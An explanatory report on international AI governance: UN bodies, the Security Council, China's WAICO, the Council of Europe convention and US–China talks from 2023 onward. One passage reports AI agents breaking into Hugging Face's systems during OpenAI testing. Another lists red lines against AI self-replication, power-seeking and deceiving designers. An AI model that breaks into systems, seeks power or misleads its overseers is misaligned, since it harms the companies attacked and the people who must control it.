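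The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge of the Geneva summit and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on it, ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use, in the words of NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, so safety is back on the programme. The Swiss also want "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. If that means a small permanent staff, they might follow up on the thresholds.

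## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The United Nations has a permanent staff and nearly every country as a member, which the summits lack. Since August 2025 it has also had a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China and 28 other countries founded a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drafted the first treaty meant to bind governments in how they use AI.

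| Body or text | Who belongs | What it can do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Summarise research each year | Voted against appointing the members | Voted for them |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all governments, companies and others | Hold a discussion of up to two days each year | Calls it overreach | Supports it |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Impose legal duties, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Has a veto; opposes a global regulator | Has a veto; asks for stronger rules |
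| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Promote cooperation on AI | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify it | Require them to protect human rights when they use AI | Signed in 2024 but has not ratified | Took no part |

### Two resolutions and a compact

In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where every member country has one vote, passed two resolutions on the civilian use of AI. The United States led work on the first, adopted on 21 March, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on governments not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. China led work on the second, adopted on 1 July, which called on richer countries to help poorer ones acquire AI skills and equipment. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China could cite against American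 export controls.

Each government supported the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Agreement was easy partly because such resolutions are only recommendations. But the governments wanted to discuss different things, as the Biden administration's text began with safety and rights and China's began with access.

World leaders combined the two subjects that September in the Global Digital Compact, which they attached to the longer Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last minute to add a passage against interference in countries' internal affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The compact, a political commitment, promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but left the details for later. Negotiators led by Spain and Costa Rica took almost a year to settle them.

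On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, the resolution that established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so American and Chinese experts cannot dominate it. Members must disclose any financial or personal interests that might bias them.

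The panel's main task is to write one report a year summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. Governments do not have to approve the report's wording, as they do with the UN climate panel. The panel has no power to demand information from a company or enter a laboratory.

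The Global Dialogue has even less power. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and covers seven broad subjects, including safety, human rights and open-source software. Afterwards two ambassadors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary that no government has to accept.

For the second Dialogue, in 2027, the co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This is the only negotiation the UN General Assembly asked for. The Assembly will use these understandings in its review of the Global Digital Compact, during the session that begins in September 2027, and may decide then whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. It provided no new money for either body, so the UN must staff both from existing resources and ask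 for donations.

Neither the UN panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. António Guterres criticised this restriction at the first Dialogue, saying that AI "does not respect that line" and that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Governments discuss weapons in other UN committees, so a frontier model sold to both banks and armies comes up in two separate sets of talks.

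### How Washington came to vote no

The Trump administration let the August 2025 resolution pass without asking for a vote. The same morning, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were therefore willing to object alone, but did not yet think the AI bodies were worth opposing.

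They changed their approach within a month. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). He also called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. UN members formally launched the Dialogue the next day (IISD, *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*).

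That autumn, the United States repeated the objection in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". It also predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The administration was praising AI as a tool for checking on other countries, as Trump had done with biological weapons, while rejecting UN supervision of AI.

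In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. It would normally have done this without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

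The two abstentions came from Tunisia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian delegate supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who he said had a senior role at a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the panel's members to publish their rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat help for poorer countries as a "core issue".

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

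This objection to the panel is weak. The panel's forty members summarise published research and cannot regulate anyone, and the resolution forbids them to recommend policies. The objection is stronger against the Dialogue, because "common understandings" could become the first draft of international standards, and American companies would have the most to lose from standards they disliked. But the United States could have argued against such standards during the negotiations in 2027. It lost some influence over the panel's work through its vote, which did not stop the appointments.

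Washington has left some room for cooperation outside such bodies. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). He added that officials were still talking to allies about a coordinated response to some national security threats. Earlier that year, Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit that AI governance "must be local". These statements are compatible with a deal between a few governments about a specific danger, which is roughly what the administration later discussed with China.

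### What the panel and the Dialogue did in 2026

The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue, warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026) and that policymakers might not get the evidence they needed until it was too late to act (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

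These conclusions resemble those of the International AI Safety Report, which is unsurprising because Bengio leads both. The political difference is that the UN panel can present its findings to all 193 UN members, including many that never had an expert at the summits. But the United States backs neither the panel nor the latest Safety Report, so the United States and China still have no shared account of the risks.

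In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. In September the UN's scientific panel concluded that the incident gave no guarantee that people could reliably keep such agents under control, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. The panel also called for stronger protections, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). It reached its finding within about two months, which is very fast for the UN, but it could not require OpenAI or the American government to respond.

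The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. According to EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and equipment first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

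That ranking explains much about AI diplomacy. A government with no frontier AI company has little to regulate, and its most immediate problem is that its hospitals and universities cannot afford the technology. It may also doubt that anything it says about losing control of AI will affect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

EJIL: Talk! compared the statements delegations made in Geneva and found no common position on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Turkey. Delegations also said very little about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. According to the blog, wider access to AI was the only subject on which the Dialogue might produce commitments.

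Many speakers at the Dialogue called for a global system of AI governance, but the conference has no procedure for adopting a joint text, and no government took on a new duty in Geneva. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) made the outcome sound firmer than it was by reporting that the Dialogue itself had called for such a system.

Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the meeting, and officials discussed a UN fund for AI but had not decided its size. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments not to wait for all 193 members before protecting children. Donmez quotes her as saying, "We don't have to wait until the next global dialogue". Later that week she admitted agreement among all UN members was "almost impossible".

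A few days later, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, launched a third body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Its job is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, not to make rules. Stokel-Walker reports complaints that it has no members from civil society or universities, who might be the first to notice harm. The commission does bring American and Chinese companies together under a UN agency, which their governments have found harder to do.

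### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose a legal duty about AI on every country. To do so, it needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, so either the United States or China could block a resolution on AI.

Britain chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, as the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired another meeting in December 2024. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the September 2025 debate at which Kratsios rejected global governance, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds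 high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. None of the three meetings led to a resolution.

France arranged the meeting of 23 September 2026. It was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems and the possibility of people losing control of them, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio briefed the Council. Altman and Amodei lead two of the companies that Council members would have to regulate if they took the warnings seriously.

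Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly. He made the most detailed requests, asking governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, agree on common standards for testing models, improve verification and create an international system for reporting serious accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

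Altman warned that people might lose control of AI completely, or that one person, company or country might use the strongest models to impose its views on everyone else. He wanted accountable governments to set standards for assessing models' abilities and risks, for safeguards and for reporting incidents. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he said, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

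Delangue disagreed about the main danger. AI agents had just attacked his company, which had used AI to defend itself, and he concluded that the worst risk was an imbalance between attackers and defenders, or between powerful countries and the rest. He therefore wanted open models to remain widely available. His company's business is hosting them, but the argument also appeals to developing countries and to China.

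Bengio, the bleakest speaker, said the dangers were "real and imminent" and that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if people did them. He argued that companies admitted their products might cause a catastrophe but had offered no convincing technical solution, and that the race between them was a choice.

The governments' requests were much less specific:

- France wanted an international framework for AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age.
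- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave the prevention of disasters to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.
- The United States opposed a global regulator. Kratsios wanted each government to develop its own expertise and to limit international work to sharing good practice.

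The meeting appears to have produced no agreed text. Hürriyet Daily News, Arab News and Asharq Al-Awsat all describe speeches and mention no resolution, joint statement or vote. The American position made an agreed text very unlikely, although Kratsios did not object to everything on Amodei's list. For example, governments could share testing methods as good practice without creating any new authority.

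The speeches most closely matched later events on accident reporting. Amodei asked for an international mechanism and Fu Cong asked for emergency arrangements a few days before Washington and Beijing announced their own incident channel. But the other 13 members of the Council and Hugging Face's customers would not learn of an incident through a channel between two governments.

### China's route from principles to an organisation

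Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative came out two weeks before the 2023 Bletchley summit. Besides calling for human control of AI, it asserted every country's equal right to develop the technology, whatever the country's size or political system. It opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in Chinese diplomacy usually means American sanctions and export controls. It also supported talks within the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

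China's government published a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points covered shared computing facilities, technical standards, data, energy use and safety, as well as support for the new UN panel and Dialogue. They were proposals to other governments, with no deadlines. Trump had published his own AI Action Plan three days earlier, and CSIS notes that one of its aims was to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

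Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it.

The agreement founding WAICO is, in form, China's most ambitious step in AI diplomacy. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, called the agreement a treaty, and governments normally create such organisations by treaty. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for the Chinese government as a whole, so the agreement ranks above deals a single Chinese ministry can make. Founding agreements usually take effect only after enough signatories have ratified or approved them.

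A treaty that creates an organisation may require its members only to pay their share of the costs, respect the staff's legal immunity and follow its decision-making procedures, without binding them to do anything about AI. The agreement's published aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its principles include the purposes of the UN Charter, "extensive consultation" and a "people-centered approach". Xinhua mentions no safety standard that members must meet, no power to inspect and no penalty.

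Such aims are too vague to pass the American lawyers' test for a binding promise. WAICO could still develop stronger rules later, as the IAEA did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new work. This would be harder for WAICO, because the United States is not a member and the other countries have few frontier models to regulate.

The founders are mostly developing countries. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, counted 12 from Asia, 10 from Africa, and the rest from Europe and Latin America, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of the published accounts lists a member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

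The phrase "28 national partnerships", used of China after the Shanghai conference, probably refers to WAICO's 29 founding members, not counting China. Nobody has described 28 separate agreements. If that is right, the partnerships commit each country to membership of an organisation with broad aims, but not to buying Chinese systems, adopting Chinese rules or limiting its own AI.

Xi did make one measurable promise in Shanghai. He said China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review. Divided evenly among the Group of 77's more than 130 members, that is seven or eight places per country a year. This would help a small ministry but will do little to close the gap between rich and poor countries.

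### The case for WAICO and against it

China argues that a few rich countries have been writing the rules for everyone. Xi said WAICO was China's answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries, and would be a milestone in the history of AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading international institution. Guterres attended the signing, where he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

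Good evidence supports the complaint about representation. Kenya was the only African founder of the network that tests frontier models, and the G7, which has no developing country as a member, has set AI principles. Governments' submissions to the UN Dialogue also suggest that China has correctly understood what most of them want. Washington offers them American exports and financing, which are attractive to them as customers but give them no vote.

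Critics suspect China's motives. CSIS, an American research institute, argues that the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a way to reduce the American lead in AI and win influence, especially as the United States leaves international bodies. WAICO adds to this suspicion. In 2023 Xi supported an institution within the UN framework, but China then created WAICO outside the UN, and its headquarters and probably many of its staff will be in Shanghai.

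This criticism is fair but incomplete. Governments usually set up organisations to increase their own influence, as the United States did after 1945, but members may still benefit. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that also deal with Washington, so WAICO is not simply a club of authoritarian governments. A country that joins loses little and may gain some training.

WAICO's small membership is a more serious problem. When China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade earlier, 57 countries, including Britain and Germany, joined at the start despite American objections. The bank had billions of dollars to lend. WAICO has so far attracted about half as many founders, far fewer than the 117 countries that voted to appoint the UN panel. Many governments that like China's message on access seem content to hear it at the UN without joining WAICO.

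China is the only WAICO founder whose companies build models close to the strongest American ones, so the organisation cannot settle questions about frontier AI between China and the United States. WAICO could help if China used it to spread safety testing among countries that adopt Chinese open models. Xi said in Shanghai that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" through laws and technical standards, but those are Chinese measures, and WAICO has no known role in enforcing them.

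### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law shows what governments will accept in a legally binding agreement. It opened for signature in September 2024 after negotiations among the Council of Europe's members, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. All three have signed it, as have Britain, Israel and the EU.

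Countries that sign the convention must also ratify it to become parties. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

Parties must make sure their public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, tell people in appropriate cases that they are dealing with a machine, and give victims a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses are bad enough to need a ban or a moratorium, but each government decides that for itself.

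The convention's exemptions cover most of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not apply to national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is also exempt unless testing could interfere with people's rights, so the convention might not cover a dangerous model still in a laboratory until someone had been put at risk.

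The convention is weakest on private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Each party can either apply the convention's duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. American negotiators had pressed for this kind of freedom. It made an American signature possible in 2024, but it also means two parties could treat the same company very differently.

Enforcement depends on governments reporting on themselves. Each party must have an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, then regularly. The conference can discuss a poor report and make recommendations, but the convention creates no court, inspectors or fines. This is more enforcement than WAICO's published aims provide, but much less than nuclear safeguards do.

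The United States signed under Biden on the first day. Ratification under Trump looks very unlikely, given his officials' view of global governance, and without it the United States doesn't have to carry out the treaty's duties. China took no part in the negotiations. After the convention takes effect, the Council of Europe could invite China to join, but only if every party agreed. If it joined, China would have to protect privacy, free expression and democratic processes from its own use of AI. Its military systems and much of its laboratory research would be exempt.

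## The first US–China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold direct talks on AI in November 2023, two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Direct talks did not require consensus among dozens of countries. By the time Biden left office, the two governments had held one day of talks between officials and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

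### The promise at Woodside

Presidents Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI, but gave no details of the talks' form or content. Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, called this a "modest deliverable". According to the American readout, the talks should address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Carnegie found the Chinese statement vaguer, but Beijing had clearly accepted the plan for talks, since the state news agency Xinhua reported it the next morning under the headline *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

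Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, later told Mint that the administration had two aims (*US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*). It wanted a regular dialogue and for both governments to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. At Woodside, the Americans got a promise of talks but no commitment on nuclear weapons.

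### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which runs export controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to Geopolitechs's translation of the ministry's statement. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although The Japan Times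 reports that the officials discussed the danger of a computer starting a nuclear war.

The two governments had described the agenda differently. According to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024), American officials wanted to compare how each country defined "risk" and "safety" and what it was doing about them at home, and to discuss international governance. They expected no joint statement. China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), added "other issues of respective concern", which could cover Beijing's biggest grievance, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But an American official had already told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

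Afterwards each government published its own account. The American one is White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese government's website carried an English version of the other, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). ("PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.)

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
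|---|---|---|
| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN as "the main channel" |
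| Next step | Keep communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in California |
| Date of another meeting | None | None |

Both sides were repeating their own slogans. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" was already in the title of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and "beneficial, safe and fair" later appeared among the aims of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

Each readout also included only its own side's complaint. The American readout did not define "misuse". Before the meeting, the unnamed American official had objected to China's use of AI across its civilian, military and security sectors, which could cover almost anything from surveillance to missiles.

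The governments announced no decisions and no working group, and neither readout mentioned nuclear weapons. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that both governments were still satisfied to have had the discussion.

American participants were less satisfied in private. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Center called his counterparts professional and courteous, but said they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" while the Americans took the presidents' instructions seriously (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). Doshi blamed Beijing for putting diplomats in charge instead of its technical experts.

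These accounts agree, but every named source had worked for Biden. Doshi's complaint is the weakest, because the Foreign Ministry normally runs China's negotiations with other governments, and three technical agencies attended. China could also reasonably raise export controls at a meeting about AI. The Americans would not negotiate about them, and the Chinese did not think losing control of AI was an urgent risk, so neither delegation could make much progress on the subject it cared about most.

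Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, admits in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Neither government's readout names any such risks.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at Xi's hotel in Lima, during the APEC meeting. They talked for about two hours, according to Oman Observer's *Xi vows to work with Trump team as he meets Biden* (2024), or 90 minutes, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

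This time the readouts matched. The White House wrote that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same English wording in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that it wrote "stressed" instead of "affirmed", so negotiators had almost certainly settled the wording in advance.

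The American and Chinese readouts at first differed on the rest of the passage on AI. The American readout added that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese readout omitted both points. A few hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included them under the heading of "common understandings". The omission was probably an oversight, but anyone who read only the first Chinese account would have thought China had agreed to less.

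### Why it took more than a year

In June 2023, before the Woodside meeting, Sullivan suggested that nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop" for the command and use of their weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. By the time of the Geneva talks, the United States was pressing both China and Russia to promise to keep humans in control of those decisions, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). About 60 countries made that promise at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Xi agreed to the Lima sentence two months later.

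Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that Chinese officials are suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risk. He told the Los Angeles Times that they see a suggested limit on a capability as "a trap". The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would be departing from its partner's position by accepting it.

The United States may also have had little to offer in return, because it had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that this may have made a joint promise less attractive to China, which would have been making a new commitment while the United States only repeated an old one. Relations over nuclear weapons were also poor, and in July 2024 China suspended separate arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

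China may have agreed in Lima because the promise was narrower. The Seoul text, which China had declined, covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use them. The American policy of 2022 is also broader than the Lima sentence, requiring a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

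### What the sentence leaves out

Because the Lima statement omits the word "informing", it doesn't cover warning systems or decision support, the software that helps commanders decide what to do. Suppose an AI warning system combines radar and satellite data and warns a president that missiles will arrive in ten minutes. A second program compares his options and recommends an immediate launch. If he gives the order himself, he has kept to the statement, even though he had no time to check either system.

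It doesn't cover conventional strikes either. An AI system could choose to attack a radar station with an ordinary missile without knowing that the other side also uses the station to detect a nuclear attack. That could start the nuclear crisis the two presidents wanted to avoid.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, points out in *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* that the other nuclear powers are missing from the statement too. Nobody gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, but most armed forces will want conventional weapons that react faster than their enemies' do, so the group expects a deal on conventional autonomous weapons to be much harder.

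There is reason to doubt that either side gave up much in Lima. Sullivan told reporters there was no imminent risk of anyone handing a launch decision to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's, and that they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement.

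Sullivan defended the statement by saying that the two countries had to start somewhere. He thought the greater danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. But he also said he was not predicting further steps and that Trump's team had given him no assurances. The presidents had agreed on no follow-up, so the statement depended on an administration that had not helped write it.

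The five questions give different results for the three meetings.

| Question | Woodside, 2023 | Geneva, 2024 | Lima, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a text that both sides published? | No, only two readouts | No, only two readouts | No joint document, but one nearly identical sentence |
| Does it require anything specific? | Holding talks | No | Keeping one decision in human hands |
| Does it name an office or a date? | No | No | No |
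| Can anyone check? | Yes, because the talks would be public knowledge | There was nothing to check | No |
| What happened afterwards? | The Geneva talks | No second round | No follow-up talks under Biden |

The Woodside promise to hold talks on AI worked best, although it sounds the emptiest. It was easy to keep, and everyone could see whether the two governments had kept it. To check the Lima promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, an inspector would have to examine the most secret computers in both countries.

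### Why there was no second round

In its account of Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024, China mentioned holding a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time. The two governments did not hold one before the American election that November. The Geneva talks had produced no shared agenda to continue, and after the election Biden's officials had only weeks left in office.

RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research institute, warned in May 2024 that Trump might suspend the talks if he won. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue them, but that the team was "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. He is not a neutral source, but later reporting supports his account. Mint described the AI talks that the two governments considered in May 2026 as their first engagement on the subject under Trump's second administration.

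China was still willing to talk to other countries. In May 2025 it held a dialogue on AI with Britain in Beijing, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four of the agencies that had gone to Geneva took part, this time led by the head of the ministry's arms control department. This suggests that Washington was mainly responsible for the gap in US–China talks in 2025. It does not show that China would have been more forthcoming with the Americans than it was in Geneva, since Britain's export controls matter much less to Chinese AI companies than American ones do.

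In 2025 the American and Chinese governments dealt with AI mostly as a question of trade. They argued about which chips Nvidia could sell to China, and about China's restrictions on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year truce over tariffs and rare earths. China's readout listed AI, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases among the promising fields for cooperation and called on officials to talk more about them. The American summary of the deal covered trade and drugs and contained no commitment on AI safety. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. Neither government announced talks on AI risk or repeated the Lima sentence.

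### What scholars and companies did meanwhile

Track two dialogues, which are talks between scholars, former officials or companies rather than serving officials, began before the government talks and continued throughout them. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years in a track two dialogue on AI and national security, which began about four years before Woodside. They describe shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. The officials' readouts from Geneva did not record this kind of overlap.

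The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments.

The most detailed public text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

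- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- take action to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help someone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- mislead its designers about whether it might do any of these things.

Several eminent Chinese computer scientists signed this list two months before Chinese officials in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic worry. The scientists could write a clear list because they weren't responsible for upholding it and had no export controls to bargain over. In 2026, Center thought that more Chinese researchers were taking the risks seriously and that China's leaders were speaking about them a little more openly. These meetings may be part of the reason, though nobody has shown that they are.

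Sullivan wants track two dialogues to continue but says there is "no substitute" for talks between governments. The dialogues probably helped officials understand each other's arguments before Lima, but there is no public evidence that the dialogues changed Xi's mind about the nuclear statement.

### Where the documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between the two countries. They analysed more than 40 AI policy documents from American and Chinese governments and companies in their original languages. Using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI rules, they compared the risks that each country's documents mentioned and the responses they favoured.

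Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap between US and Chinese documents on several subjects, which they recommend as starting points for dialogue. Documents from both countries contain concerns about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms, and support for involving a wide range of groups in governance and using AI itself to improve safety.

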